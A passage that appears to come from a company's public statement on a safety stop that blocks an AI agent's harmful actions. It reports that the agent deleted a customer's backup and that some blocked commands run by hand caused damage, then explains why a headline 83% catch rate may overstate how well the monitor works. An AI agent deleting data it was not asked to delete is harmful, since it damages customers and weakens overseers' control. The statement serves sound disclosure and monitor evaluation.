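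| Harm outside the count | Programmers ran 310 blocked commands by hand, and 4 of these did damage. |
| Incidents | One. The agent deleted a customer's backup on August 3. The company detected this on August 9, told the customer on August 10 and is disclosing it publicly in this statement. |
| Withheld | The exact threshold and the planted test cases. An outside auditor holds both. |
| Changes and review | The threshold did not change during the period. The head of platform security owns the limit and will review it by March 1, 2027, or sooner if the agent gets a new model. |

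The company could have reported that the stop caught 150 of 180 harmful actions, or 83%, and claimed to have met its requirement. But the 30 misses in that total were all near the threshold. If there were another 530 further below it, the stop would have caught only about 21%. Planted cases might suggest that so many misses are unlikely, but the review of real actions can't rule them out. Reviewing 100,000 of those actions and finding no harm would reduce the upper estimate from 530 to about 53. The company would have to decide whether the more precise figure was worth ten times as much reviewing time.
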